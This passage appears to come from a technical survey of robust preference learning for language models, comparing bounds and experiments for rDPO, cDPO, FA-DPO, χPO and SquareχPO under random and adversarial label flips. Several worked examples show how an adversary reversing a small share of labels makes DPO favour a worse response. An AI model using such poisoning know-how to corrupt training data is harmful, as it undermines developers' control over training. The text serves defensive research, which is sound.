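Algorithm 4 needs a finite κ to learn the rewards and a finite ν to plan. The finite ν is needed because of the substitution λ_h = Λ_hβ_h. A policy that relies on rarely covered features requires a long β_h, and the search is limited to β_h up to a fixed length. In the three-response example, if 10% of the comparisons involve C, the policy that always picks C needs a β of length 10, so its ν is 10² = 100. The proof sets the maximum length to ν, but √ν would be enough and would make the bound 10 times smaller here.

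Mandal and colleagues point out that a finite κ is enough for a rate of √ε in ordinary offline reinforcement learning. It is an open question whether the same is true for preferences over several steps.

The paper gives two versions of its final bound. Proposition 5.4 states νH²d^(3/2)√ε, while the summary table multiplies this by 1/γ. Neither follows directly from Theorem 5.1, which adds the planner's error to the pessimism term. With plentiful data, the sum is of order

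νH²d^(3/2)√ε + (1/γ)√(κεH) · d^(1/4).

The proposition omits the second term, so neither 1/γ nor κ appears in its bound. The table's bound covers that term unless √κ exceeds νH^(3/2)d^(5/4), but it needlessly multiplies the planner's error by 1/γ. For H = d = 10 and κ = ν = 1, the missing term is about a quarter of the printed term if reward differences stay below 5, and about 39 times the printed term if they can reach 10.

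### From the least favorable reward to a safe policy

Algorithms 3 and 4 both end by planning for the average parameters θ̄. But the best policy for the least favorable reward need not be safe under the other rewards in Θ.

Suppose the comparisons of A with B show that B's reward is between 0.4 and 0.6, while C's could be anything from −0.8 to 0.8. With A as the baseline, the minimum of V* − R is 0.4, which occurs whenever B's reward is 0.4 and C's is at most 0.4. The search lowers C's reward only while C looks best, so it tends to stop with C just below B. A planner with a small error may then choose C, whose true reward may be −0.8.

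The published proof does not rule this out. It bounds the difference between the minima of two functions by the smallest distance between the functions, when it should use the largest.

The problem is worse when the slack is large. For H = d = 10 and ε = 1%, the slack is at least 1.90. Setting θ = 0 gives every label probability 1/2, so the average log-likelihood is −0.69. Since ℓ(θ̂) cannot exceed zero, this is within the slack, and θ = 0 is in Θ whatever the labels are. It also minimizes V* − R, which is never negative. But all policies have the same value under θ = 0, so the planner could return any of them. Reducing the constant in the slack from 6 to 2 would help only if θ̂ gave the labels a typical probability above 94%.

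A standard fix for Algorithm 4 is to keep the policy from each iteration and pick one at random at the start of each episode, instead of planning for θ̄. Subgradient descent guarantees that, on average, these policies' advantage over the baseline is at most slightly larger under the parameters θ_t from their own iterations than under any fixed θ in Θ. Each policy is also nearly optimal for its own θ_t. So under every θ in Θ, the mixture's advantage is at least the pessimistic optimum minus small errors, and the √ε rate still holds. If Θ contains θ = 0, the pessimistic optimum is zero, and the guarantee is only that the mixture does about as well as the baseline.

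### Is coverage of one policy enough?

The search raises another difficulty when there are several steps, because Theorems 4.3 and 5.1 assume that the planner is accurate for every reward the search tries. Mandal and colleagues derive this accuracy from coverage of a single target policy, but the best policy changes with the reward. For some θ in Θ, the best policy may reach states that are missing from the data, and then no planner can estimate V*(θ) reliably.

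As written, the results therefore require the data to cover the best policy for each reward in the search, not just one good policy. A pessimistic planner might avoid this requirement by competing only with policies that the data cover, but the proofs would have to change.

Experiments do not yet fill these gaps. The July 2026 version of the paper mentions preliminary simulations in a large grid world (a simple navigation task) but does not report their design or results.

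### One step and corrupted labels

Most of these difficulties disappear in a single-step problem. The learner doesn't have to predict future states, so it can maximize the pessimistic value directly. Zhou and colleagues do this for an adversary who changes only labels. They fit θ̂ by ordinary maximum likelihood and use a confidence set whose radius Γ includes a corruption term √ε/γ.

The pessimism argument for clean data needs only that the set contains θ⋆, so it carries over unchanged. Let x be the feature difference between a response from the comparison policy π† and one from the baseline, and let u = E[x]. Then

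gap ≤ 2Γ√(uᵀ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹u).

To express this through κ, let S = E[xxᵀ].

1. For λ of order (d/n)log(n/δ) or more, replacing the observed Σ̂ by its expected value Σ changes the quantity under the root by at most a factor of 3.
2. By the definition of κ, S is at most κΣ in every direction, so uᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹u ≤ κ · uᵀS⁻¹u.
3. By Jensen's inequality, uᵀS⁻¹u ≤ E[xᵀS⁻¹x], and this expectation equals d.

Inserting the radius gives their Theorem 6.1:

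gap ≤ C√(dκ(π†)) · (√ε/γ + (1/γ)√((d + log(1/δ))/n) + B√λ).

The factor √d in front of the bound is unnecessary. For every vector w, (wᵀu)² ≤ wᵀSw, because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. Choosing w = S⁻¹u gives uᵀS⁻¹u ≤ 1, so 1 can replace the d in step 3. With 4,096 features, this makes the bound 64 times smaller.

An example shows how the larger radius protects the learner. Suppose B is worth 0.5 and C is worth 0. In a very large dataset, 1% of the comparisons are between C and A, and the rest are between B and A. At ε = 0.2%, the adversary can reverse a fifth of the labels that involve C, which raises C's win rate from 50% to 70% and its estimated reward from 0 to 0.85. A learner that maximizes estimated reward picks C and loses 0.5. If the length of θ is limited to 1, the radius is √0.002 × 5.09 ≈ 0.23. The penalty is 0.23 for B and 2.3 for C, so their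 pessimistic values are about 0.27 and −1.4. A pessimistic learner that must choose one response picks B.

Zhou and colleagues contrast their √ε bound with the ε^(1/4) bound of Mandal and colleagues, and acknowledge that their own setting, where only labels are corrupted, is easier. But the comparison overstates the difference in single-step problems. The fourth root comes from the planner's error, which is zero in single-step problems if the learner knows the prompt distribution, as Zhou and colleagues also assume. With f = 0, the bound in Theorem 4.3 is then also of order √ε. The single-step method's clearer advantage is its simplicity, since it needs no trimming or repeated planning.

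### The three rates side by side

The table leaves out all other factors, which differ between the results and can be large.

| Corruption fraction | ε (lower bound) | √ε (Theorem 6.1, Algorithm 4) | ε^(1/4) (Algorithm 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

To halve the loss from corruption, one has to divide ε by 4 at the rate √ε, but by 16 at ε^(1/4).

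## What does robust DPO guarantee when labels flip at random?

A learner who knows the flip rate ρ can correct for the average effect of random flips. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) builds this correction into the DPO loss to give robust DPO (rDPO). The harm from random flips then shrinks to zero as the number of comparisons grows, unlike the harm from an adversary.

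### A loss that cancels the flips

For one comparison, let h be the expression inside σ in the DPO loss, which is the reward advantage that the policy implies for the recorded winner. The loss for this comparison is then ℓ(h) = −log σ(h), and reversing the label turns h into −h. Now give the recorded label a weight u and the reversed label a weight v, so that the new loss is uℓ(h) + vℓ(−h). Let m be the advantage that the policy implies for the response the person really preferred. Then h = m with probability 1 − ρ and h = −m with probability ρ, and the average loss is

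[(1 − ρ)u + ρv] · ℓ(m) + [ρu + (1 − ρ)v] · ℓ(−m).

This equals the clean loss ℓ(m) if the first bracket is 1 and the second is 0. Solving the two equations gives u = (1 − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ) and v = −ρ/(1 − 2ρ), so the rDPO loss is

[(1 − ρ)ℓ(h) − ρℓ(−h)] / (1 − 2ρ).

At a flip rate of 20%, the weights are 1.33 and −0.33. The coefficient of ℓ(m) is 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, and the coefficient of ℓ(−m) is 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0. The ℓ(−m) term cancels for every policy, and the learner doesn't need to know which labels flipped.

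The correction works only on average. For a single comparison, the flips give the loss a standard deviation of |m|√(ρ(1 − ρ))/(1 − 2ρ), which is 0.67|m| at ρ = 20% and 2.4|m| at ρ = 40%.

### Why label smoothing goes the wrong way

An older remedy, conservative DPO (cDPO), uses the positive weights 1 − ρ and ρ. It is a form of label smoothing, a common way to stop a model from becoming too confident in noisy labels. Since ℓ(−h) = ℓ(h) + h, both methods amount to DPO with an extra linear term:

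- cDPO: ℓ(h) + ρh
- rDPO: ℓ(h) − ρh/(1 − 2ρ)

The extra terms have opposite signs. Random flips make preferences look weaker than they are. A correction has to strengthen them, but cDPO weakens them further. Suppose a response truly wins 90% of the time and 20% of the labels flip, so it wins 74% of the recorded comparisons. With unlimited data on this pair, the methods give these results.

| Method | Fitted win rate | Implied reward advantage |
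|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74% | 1.05 |
| cDPO | 64% | 0.59 |
| rDPO | 90% | 2.20 |

All three methods still favor the better response in each pair, but the bias can reverse a choice when the learner combines several comparisons. Let A, B, C and D have rewards 0, 3, 2.8 and 1.4, and suppose people compared B with A, D with A, and C with D. At a 20% flip rate, DPO estimates B's reward as 1.22 and C's as 0.76 + 0.76 = 1.52, so it wrongly ranks C above B. cDPO does the same, with estimates of 0.68 for B and 0.88 for C. More data would not help either method, while rDPO recovers the true rewards.

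rDPO has a weakness of its own. Its linear term lets the loss on a comparison fall without limit as h grows. If people compare each pair only once, as is usual for language models, a flexible policy can keep lowering the loss by becoming ever more confident in every recorded label, including the flipped ones. The theory avoids this by limiting the length of θ.

### The bound and its assumptions

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume that clean labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that flips are independent with a known rate below one half, and that both responses in each comparison come from the starting policy. For log-linear policies with parameters of length at most B, they first bound the data-weighted error. With Δ = θ̂ − θ⋆ and A = Σ̂ + λI, with probability at least 1 − δ,

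√(ΔᵀAΔ) ≤ C/(γβ(1 − 2ρ)) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n) + C′B√λ.

They then show that the gap to π⋆, the solution of the KL-regularized objective, is at most r_max√(κ_Π/2) times this error, where r_max is the largest possible reward. This step requires the starting policy to cover every feature direction. The rate in their abstract, √(d/n)/(1 − 2ρ), leaves out the factors for coverage, curvature and β.

Label noise affects the guarantee only through the factor 1/(1 − 2ρ). The linear term changes the slope of the rDPO loss but not its curvature, so the earlier argument for logistic regression still applies. The adversary's contribution c drops out because the correction makes each record's expected gradient zero at the true parameters. The remaining sampling noise is up to 1/(1 − 2ρ) times larger than before and shrinks as 1/√n.

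For example, with d = 10, ρ = 40% and 10,000 comparisons, √(d/n)/(1 − 2ρ) is 0.16, which is larger than √ε = 0.10, the corresponding term for an adversary who controls 1% of the labels. With a million comparisons, the random-flip term falls to 0.016, but the adversary's term is still 0.10.

A learner probably cannot avoid the factor 1/(1 − 2ρ). Random flips are the same noise that randomized response adds to make labels private, and Zhou and colleagues argue from known lower bounds for private data that the factor is necessary when the flip rate is between about 27% and 50%. However, the error is guaranteed to vanish as n grows only for log-linear policies. For neural networks, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' bound has an extra term that does not shrink with n.

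### Two published rates for one method

The abstract of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' paper gives a rate of n^(−1/2), but Zhou and colleagues write that the paper proves only n^(−1/4) in the general case. Both statements are accurate. The step from estimation error to lost reward requires λ to be at least of order √(d log(d/δ)/n), so the B√λ term in the error bound is of order (d/n)^(1/4) up to logarithms. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues give this slower rate themselves, and obtain n^(−1/2) when the observed matrix Σ̂ is invertible, which lets them set λ = 0.

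Strictly, invertibility is not enough, because a nearly singular Σ̂ can still be a poor estimate of the true Σ. But if the smallest eigenvalue of Σ is ξ > 0, a dataset of order d log(d/δ)/ξ² comparisons is enough. The slower rate therefore matters mainly for datasets smaller than this, which for d = 10 and ξ = 0.01 means fewer than about 100,000 comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Zhou and colleagues prove a rate of n^(−1/2), up to logarithms, without requiring Σ̂ to be invertible. They do this by comparing Σ̂ with Σ more precisely than the original proof did. The original proof takes the largest sampling error in any direction, about √(d/n), and makes λ large enough to cover an error of that size in every direction. But sampling errors are much smaller in directions that the data rarely cover. If a pair makes up 0.01% of 10,000 comparisons, its observed share is typically off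 by 0.01 percentage points, whereas 1/√n is 1 percentage point. A λ of order (d/n)log(n/δ) is therefore enough.

With d = 10 and logarithms ignored, raising n from 10,000 to a million reduces √λ from 0.18 to 0.056 in the original proof and from 0.032 to 0.0032 in the newer one. The faster rate holds for rDPO without any change to the method, because λ appears only in the proofs.

### Experiments with rDPO

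Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO on two tasks. In the first, GPT-2 Large, a 2019 language model, had to continue IMDb movie reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The researchers kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, trained on 10,000 of them, and flipped each label with probability 40%. After 1,000 training steps, the mean rewards were as follows.

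| Method | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels | 0.99 |
| rDPO | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.83 |

By the bound's scaling, 10,000 labels with 40% flips give the same guarantee as about 400 clean ones. rDPO lost nothing, which suggests the task was easy. The researchers also applied both corrections to a separate reward model, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. The unbiased correction scored 0.94, label smoothing 0.87 and no correction 0.78, so label smoothing helped there, although it hurt DPO.

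The second task used Anthropic's helpful–harmless dialogues, with no added flips. The true flip rate is unknown, so the researchers tried values from 10% to 40% and found that 10% worked best for rDPO. They then used another language model as a judge to measure how much training improved the model's win rate against the preferred responses in the dataset.

| Method | Improvement, GPT-2 Large | Improvement, Llama-2-7B |
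|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.2% | 45.8% |
| cDPO | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| rDPO | 24.3% | 51.2% |

This is weaker evidence for the correction because the researchers chose the flip rate to suit rDPO, reused it for cDPO, and reported no error bars.

Zhou and colleagues ran a smaller test on 1,697 synthetic choices about personal finance. At a flip rate of 38%, rDPO beat the starting model in 65.8% of comparisons, and DPO beat it in 60.4%. At 47.5%, the win rates were 59.0% for rDPO and 55.4% for DPO. The standard deviations over five runs were as high as 5.6 points. By the bound's scaling, the training labels at 47.5% were equivalent to only about four clean ones, so noise correction is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the methods. rDPO trained on deliberately flipped labels also outperformed DPO trained on clean ones, which the theory does not predict.

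### When plain DPO tolerates noise

In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2026) study DPO and two relatives with other loss functions, IPO and SLiC, without any correction for label noise. They bound the share of new comparisons that the trained model ranks wrongly. This share does not measure how much reward the policy loses.

The analysis covers two kinds of noise. The first, mislabeling, flips labels at random. Under the second, uncertainty, the better response is labeled as preferred with probability σ(reward difference/ω), so labels are noisier when the two rewards are close. At ω = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry model, which the rest of the theory treats as clean data.

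The proof assumes that prompts form two clusters in the model's feature space, one for each possible answer, and that training stops before the boundary between the answers has moved far from its initial direction. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the error rate stays exponentially small in the number of features until ρ comes within order √(log N/N) of one half, where N is the number of comparisons. This is consistent with the bias of plain DPO, because flips weaken a preference without reversing it, and the model here only has to learn one boundary.

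The theorem's conditions are very demanding. If 2φ is the angle between the clusters, one condition requires tan φ ≤ √log N and another cos φ < 1/5. Both can hold only if N is at least e²⁴, or about 26 billion. The limit on tan φ looks like an artifact of the proof, since clusters that are farther apart should be easier to separate. Even without that limit, the constants would require at least 10 million comparisons.

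The practical case therefore rests on experiments. Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25% of the helpful–harmless labels are noisy, well above the 10% setting that worked best for rDPO, so they used cleaner Anthropic datasets of statements that do or do not express a given attitude. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with flip rates from 0% to 50%. Consistent with the theory, accuracy held until higher flip rates on the dataset whose two groups of statements were farther apart in feature space.

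### Flips that depend on the example

People may mislabel long or confusing responses more often than short ones. An average flip rate of 10% could then come from a rate of 60% on a sixth of the pairs and zero on the rest. On that sixth, most labels would favor the worse response, and a correction based on the average rate would not fix this.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, propose flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), which estimates a separate flip probability ρᵢ for each comparison. A logistic model predicts ρᵢ from the lengths of the responses, their probabilities under the policy and their implied rewards. The policy then minimizes

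−log[(1 − ρᵢ)σ(h) + ρᵢσ(−h)],

the negative log-likelihood of the noisy label. Training alternates between the flip model and the policy.

With one fixed flip rate, the FA-DPO loss is one that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues considered and rejected as biased. Its average value differs from the clean loss, but with unlimited data its minimizer still recovers the true win rates. Unlike the rDPO loss, it is bounded below, but it is not convex. It also gives much less weight than rDPO to labels that the policy rates as unlikely. If the flip rate ρ is 20% and the policy gives a recorded label a probability of 10%, that label's weight in the gradient is 1.23 under rDPO, 0.90 under DPO and 0.21 under FA-DPO.

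Xu and colleagues prove that if the flip probabilities are correct, minimizing the expected loss on noisy data gives the same policy as minimizing the DPO loss on clean data. They also prove that if the policy's preference probabilities are correct, gradient descent on the flip model converges quickly from a good starting point. Each result depends on an assumption that the other is supposed to justify, and neither bounds the reward lost with a finite dataset.

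Learning both parts together is harder because different explanations can fit the same labels. A recorded win rate of 74% could come from a true rate of 90% with 20% flips, or from a true rate of 74% with no flips. Only the assumed form of the flip model and the order of training can separate these two cases.

The experiments show large gains on artificial noise. The researchers built a logistic model of the same kind, flipped every label whose predicted flip probability exceeded 80%, and adjusted the model to control the total share of flips. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on the UltraFeedback dataset and measured how often it ranked clean test pairs correctly.

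| Labels flipped | DPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

With 40% of labels flipped, rDPO did worse than guessing. Its guarantee does not apply because these flips follow a rule based on the content of the responses. The test also favors FA-DPO, which fits a model of the same form as this rule, although the researchers gave it only the length features. With Llama-3.1-8B and 40% flips, FA-DPO reached 78.9%, rDPO 64.0% and DPO 65.0%.

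The row with no added flips is the only one that tests naturally occurring noise. FA-DPO ranked more pairs correctly than plain DPO there, but its responses beat the starting model's 66.9% of the time, compared with 67.0% for plain DPO's.

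## What can DPO-style methods guarantee when an adversary chooses the flips?

rDPO can cancel random flips because they follow a known rule. An adversary's flips don't, so no fixed correction removes them. Zhou and colleagues analyze rDPO under strong contamination of labels. Their Theorem 6.3 bounds the gap to π⋆, the solution of the KL-regularized objective. For log-linear policies with parameters of length at most B, with probability at least 1 − δ,

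gap ≤ C · B√κ_Π · (√ε/γ + (1/γ)√((d + log(1/δ))/n) + βB√λ).

The last two terms shrink roughly like 1/√n, but √ε/γ stays the same no matter how many comparisons are added. Without random flips, rDPO is the same as DPO, so the bound also covers ordinary DPO. Some defenses instead drop or down-weight influential comparisons, as in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026). Their bounds measure the distance from DPO trained on clean labels, not the lost reward.

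### From parameter error to lost reward

DPO with log-linear policies is logistic regression with β(θ − θ₀) as the unknown vector, so the earlier bound for corrupted logistic regression applies to the error u = β(θ̂ − θ⋆). Three steps convert this into a bound on lost reward. Suppose the true rewards of two responses to the same prompt differ by at most R.

1. The expected rewards of π⋆ and π̂ differ by at most R times their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of responses.
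2. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(KL(π⋆ ‖ π̂)/2).
3. For log-linear policies, the KL divergence on a prompt equals ½(θ̂ − θ⋆)ᵀV(θ̂ − θ⋆). V is the covariance of the response features under some policy π_θ whose parameters lie between θ⋆ and θ̂.

Averaged over prompts, V is half of the matrix S(π_θ) from the definition of the relative condition number, with π_θ as its own baseline. It is therefore at most κ_ΠΣ/2 in every direction. Combining the steps gives

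gap ≤ (R/β)√(κ_Π/8) · √(uᵀΣu).

Zhou and colleagues then bound R by 2βB, which cancels β and gives the form in the theorem. The bound still depends on β through B. If the reward is fixed, a smaller β requires a longer θ⋆, so B grows like R/β. In the three-response example with q = 10%, κ_Π is 5.6. With ε = 1%, R = 1, regression parameters of length at most 1 and unlimited data, the bound is 0.43 at β = 1 and 4.3 at β = 0.1, although no policy can lose more than 1. Raising β improves the bound partly because π⋆ then stays closer to the starting policy and is easier to match.

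All-policy coverage enters in step 3, because π_θ depends on where the corrupted fit ends up.

For example, suppose the starting policy picks A and B 49.5% of the time each and C 1% of the time, and the true rewards of A, B and C are 0, 0.5 and 0. About 2% of comparisons involve C. As in the earlier example of pessimism, an adversary who reverses about a fifth of the labels on these comparisons, or 0.4% of the dataset, can raise C's estimated reward to 0.85. At β = 0.1, the DPO policy then picks C 40% of the time, and the expected reward falls from 0.50 to 0.30.

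Under uniform coverage, the same steps give DPO a loss of order ε. Features have length at most 1, so the KL divergence is at most ½‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖², and with unlimited data the earlier bound on the length of u gives

gap ≤ Rε/(2βγξ).

Zhou and colleagues state a linear rate only for reward learning, but their lemmas also imply the linear rate here. In the three-response example with ξ = 0.1, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1%, the linear bound is 0.25, compared with 1.3 for the √ε bound.

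### Charging more for rare responses

χPO, a variant of DPO that Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes the need for all-policy coverage. It adds a second charge for moving away from the starting policy:

maximize E[r⋆(s, a)] − β · [KL(π ‖ π₀) + χ²(π ‖ π₀)].

The χ² divergence equals ½(W(π) − 1), where W(π) is the average of π(a | s)/π₀(a | s) over responses drawn from π. Solving for the reward, as in the derivation of DPO, gives

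r⋆(s, a) = β · g(π(a | s)/π₀(a | s)) + a term that depends only on the prompt, where g(u) = u + log u.

DPO uses log u instead of g(u). The extra u term in g(u) matters most when a policy makes a rare response much more likely. For a response to become 100 times more likely than under the starting policy, its implied reward must rise by 4.6β in DPO but by about 104β in χPO.

In the example above, χPO with the same corrupted estimates picks C only 4.5% of the time, and its expected reward is 0.46. The added caution slightly lowers expected reward on clean data, to 0.48 compared with 0.50 for DPO. The χ² penalty works like pessimism without requiring a confidence set.

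### A loss that no single label can dominate

SquareχPO, from the second 2025 paper by Zhou and colleagues, keeps the χ² charge and replaces the log loss. Assume that true rewards lie between 0 and R. For each comparison, let p be the probability that the policy implies for a win by a¹:

p = σ(β · g(π(a¹ | s)/π₀(a¹ | s)) − β · g(π(a⁰ | s)/π₀(a⁰ | s))),

with the expression inside σ clipped to the range from −2R to 2R. The method minimizes the sum of (p − z)² over the recorded labels z. Weather forecasters have long used this squared error, called the Brier score, to grade probability forecasts.

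The table compares the two losses for one label. The pull is the size of the loss's slope with respect to the implied reward difference.

| Probability the policy gives the recorded label | Log loss | Squared loss | Pull, log loss | Pull, squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

A record's squared loss is at most 1, whatever the adversary writes in it. Altering εn records therefore changes each policy's average loss by at most ε. The policy that minimizes the corrupted loss has a clean loss within 2ε of the best, so once sampling noise is negligible, its average squared error in win probabilities is of order ε and its typical error is of order √ε.

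This argument doesn't depend on how the adversary picks the records, or on whether it rewrites the responses as well as the labels. The published theorem assumes Huber contamination, and Weng and colleagues list guarantees against stronger, adaptive adversaries as an open problem for general policy classes. The argument seems to give such a guarantee at the rate √ε, but it doesn't settle whether order ε is possible.

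The log loss is unbounded without clipping, but with the same clipping it cannot exceed log(1 + e^(2R)), which is 6.0 for R = 3, so a similar argument should work with a larger constant.

With the squared loss, uncorrupted labels also have almost no effect on a policy that is confidently wrong. The loss isn't convex even for log-linear policies, so training can get stuck, but the theory assumes that it finds the exact minimum.

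### The guarantee for SquareχPO

Theorem 3.5 of the SquareχPO paper says that for any comparison policy π† there is a choice of β for which, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ C · e^(2R) · (V/R) · √W(π†) · (√(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + √ε).

V bounds the unclipped difference in implied reward between any two responses, for every policy in the class Π. Π must also contain the solution of the regularized objective.

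**Policy class.** The theorem covers any finite policy class, and its bound depends on the class only through the logarithm of its size, log|Π|. Standard covering arguments extend the theorem to infinite classes, and for log-linear policies log|Π| becomes roughly d. With random flips alone, the loss shrinks at a rate of 1/√n even for a class of neural networks, which Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' bound does not show.

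**Coverage.** Coverage matters only for the comparison policy π†. If π† samples from the best tenth of the starting policy's responses, then W(π†) = 10 and the coverage factor is 3.2. But W can be very large for a policy that always produces the same long response. If that response has 100 tokens and the starting policy gives each token a probability of 90%, then W is about 38,000.

**Reward range.** The factor e^(2R) corresponds to 1/γ in the earlier bounds. It is 7.4 for R = 1, about 400 for R = 3 and about 22,000 for R = 5.

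The choice of β requires some care. Let e be the typical error in clipped reward differences. Before β is chosen, the bound is

gap ≤ (2V/R)√W(π†) · e + βW(π†) + (2/β)(Ve/R)².

The second term comes from staying near the starting policy, and the third comes from straying too far from it on bad estimates. The best β, which gives the stated rate, is proportional to e, and e depends on ε. Weng and colleagues' remark that SquareχPO can be run without knowing ε is therefore true of the loss but not of the choice of β.

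### From √ε to ε under Huber contamination

In the same paper, Zhou and colleagues say they believe the corruption term in the squared error can fall from ε to ε² under Huber contamination. Weng and colleagues later proved this improvement, which reduces the corruption term in the gap from √ε to ε.

With unlimited data, the difference comes down to one inequality. Let p⋆ be the true win probability for a pair, p̃ the probability after contamination and p̂ the fitted one. Since p̂ fits p̃ at least as well as p⋆ does,

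E[(p̂ − p⋆)²] ≤ 2E[(p̂ − p⋆)(p̃ − p⋆)].

The original proof uses only the bounds of 1 on |p̂ − p⋆| and ε on the average corruption. The right side is then at most 2ε, so the typical error is at most √(2ε), or 0.14 at ε = 1%. But Huber contamination keeps |p̃ − p⋆| below ε for every pair, so the right side is at most 2ε times the typical error. Dividing both sides by the typical error shows that it is at most 2ε, or 0.02 at ε = 1%.

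The sharper argument can give an informative bound where the original does not. When R = V = 1, W(π†) = 10 and ε = 0.1%, with unlimited data and the best β, the original argument bounds the gap by 6.5, although the largest possible loss is 1. The sharper argument bounds it by 0.29.

Weng and colleagues leave the log loss under Huber contamination as an open question. A short calculation suggests that, with unlimited data, its error is also of order ε. The true probabilities fit the contaminated data with an average KL divergence of at most ε²/γ, and the fitted probabilities match the data at least as closely. By Pinsker's inequality, the typical error in win probabilities is at most ε(1 + √(1/(2γ))). For R = 3 this is 4.3ε, compared with 2ε for the squared loss. A proof for finite datasets would still have to bound the sampling error.

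### Preferences that no reward can represent

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. No reward function can produce this cycle. If people compare each pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward, so always choosing A looks as good as any other policy. But a policy that always chooses C would beat it 70% of the time.

The SquareχPO paper therefore replaces the best policy with the minimax winner, the policy that does best against its strongest rival. In the cycle, the minimax winner picks each response a third of the time, and no rival beats it more than half the time. A policy's advantage over another is twice its win rate, minus 1. The paper replaces the suboptimality gap with the duality gap, which is twice the strongest rival's advantage over the policy. The duality gap is 0.8 for always choosing A and 0 for the minimax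 winner.

Iterative SquareχPO has two stages.

1. Fit a function that predicts the advantage of any response over any other, by least squares on the recorded labels.
2. Improve the policy by self-play. In each round, sample an opponent's response from the current policy and use the predicted advantage over it as the reward. Then update the policy, with charges for moving away from both the starting policy and the current one. After T rounds, return an even mixture of the policies.

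The second stage uses m unlabeled samples, so corruption enters only through the first. Let 𝓛 be the class of candidate preference functions. Theorem D.3 bounds the duality gap by a constant times

U · (V log(|Π|/δ)/√m + √(log(|𝓛||Π|/δ)/n) + √(ε log(|Π|/δ))).

U is the unilateral coverage coefficient, the largest value of π(a)π_w(b)/(π₀(a)π₀(b)) over all policies π, prompts and pairs of responses, where π_w is the minimax winner. The data must therefore cover the winner paired with every possible rival. This requirement is stronger than single-policy coverage, which Huang and colleagues had shown cannot be enough for general preferences. If the starting policy picks the three responses in the cycle equally often, U is 3.

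The factor e^(2R) does not appear, because the duality gap depends on win rates, which the learner never has to convert into rewards. The sharper analysis of least squares should also improve √ε to ε here, since the corrupted labels affect only the first stage.

### Privacy noise before or after the adversary

Randomized response protects people's answers by flipping each label with a known probability ρ. Changing a person's true answer changes the probability of any recorded label by a factor of at most (1 − ρ)/ρ, a guarantee called local differential privacy. At ρ = 38% this factor is about 1.6, so a recorded label is only weak evidence of the true one.

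To undo the noise on average, the learner replaces each recorded label z by (z − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ). At ρ = 38%, a recorded 1 becomes 2.54 and a recorded 0 becomes −1.54. The factor k = 1/(1 − 2ρ), which separated the two orders in the earlier example with A and B, is 4.1 here. Reversing a label after the noise moves the corrected label by k, while reversing it before moves the corrected label's average by only 1.

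The order therefore changes the corruption term in all three bounds. The table omits the factors for coverage and reward range, and its last column uses ε = 1% and ρ = 38%.

| Result | Adversary first | Privacy noise first | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO, strong contamination (Theorem 6.3) | √ε | k√ε | 0.10 and 0.41 |
| SquareχPO, Huber contamination (Theorem 3.5) | √ε | √(kε) | 0.10 and 0.20 |
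| SquareχPO, Huber contamination (Weng and colleagues) | ε | kε | 0.010 and 0.041 |

Whether corruption comes before or after the privacy noise, the noise also multiplies the sampling term by k. If corruption comes first, the errors from privacy and corruption add. If it comes second, the noise multiplies the corruption term too. The method is the same in both cases, so the learner doesn't need to know the order. If an adversary acts both before and after the noise, the two corruption terms add.

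Zhou and colleagues suspect in their rDPO paper that √k could replace k in the first row, and a small change to their proof appears to show this. The curvature inequality for logistic regression contains a sum over the altered labels, each contributing at most k|xᵀu|/n. If the regression parameters have length at most L, then |xᵀu| is at most 2L. With unlimited data, this gives γuᵀΣ̂u ≤ 2Lkε, so the data-weighted error is at most √(2Lkε/γ).

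The change also replaces 1/γ with 1/√γ, which helps even without privacy noise. For L = 5 and ε = 1%, the corruption term falls from 15 to 3.9.

A trusted learner can protect privacy with less added error by collecting the true labels and randomizing only the final choice of policy. The SquareχPO paper analyzes a version that draws a policy at random, with probabilities that fall exponentially as the squared loss rises. The loss must be bounded so that one person's record can't change these probabilities much. If one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^b, the sampling term grows by a factor of 1 + 1/√b. At b = 0.5, this factor is 2.4, compared with 4.1 for randomized response at the same level of protection. The adversary can only act before the privacy step, so the errors from corruption and privacy add. But drawing from a large policy class this way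 is impractical, and the paper presents the result as a theoretical benchmark.

### Experiments with both kinds of noise

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the order matters for a neural network. They used the 1,697 synthetic finance pairs from their rDPO experiments, each with a low-risk and a high-risk answer written by GPT-4o. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on the low-risk answers, then trained it with rDPO on 85% of the pairs. Llama 3 70B, a larger language model, compared the resulting model's answers with the fine-tuned model's on held-out prompts. The table gives win rates with standard deviations over five random seeds, at ε = 10%.

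| Privacy flip rate ρ | Corruption first | Privacy noise first |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 69.6% ± 5.1 | 65.4% ± 5.0 |
| 38% | 64.4% ± 2.8 | 58.6% ± 2.6 |

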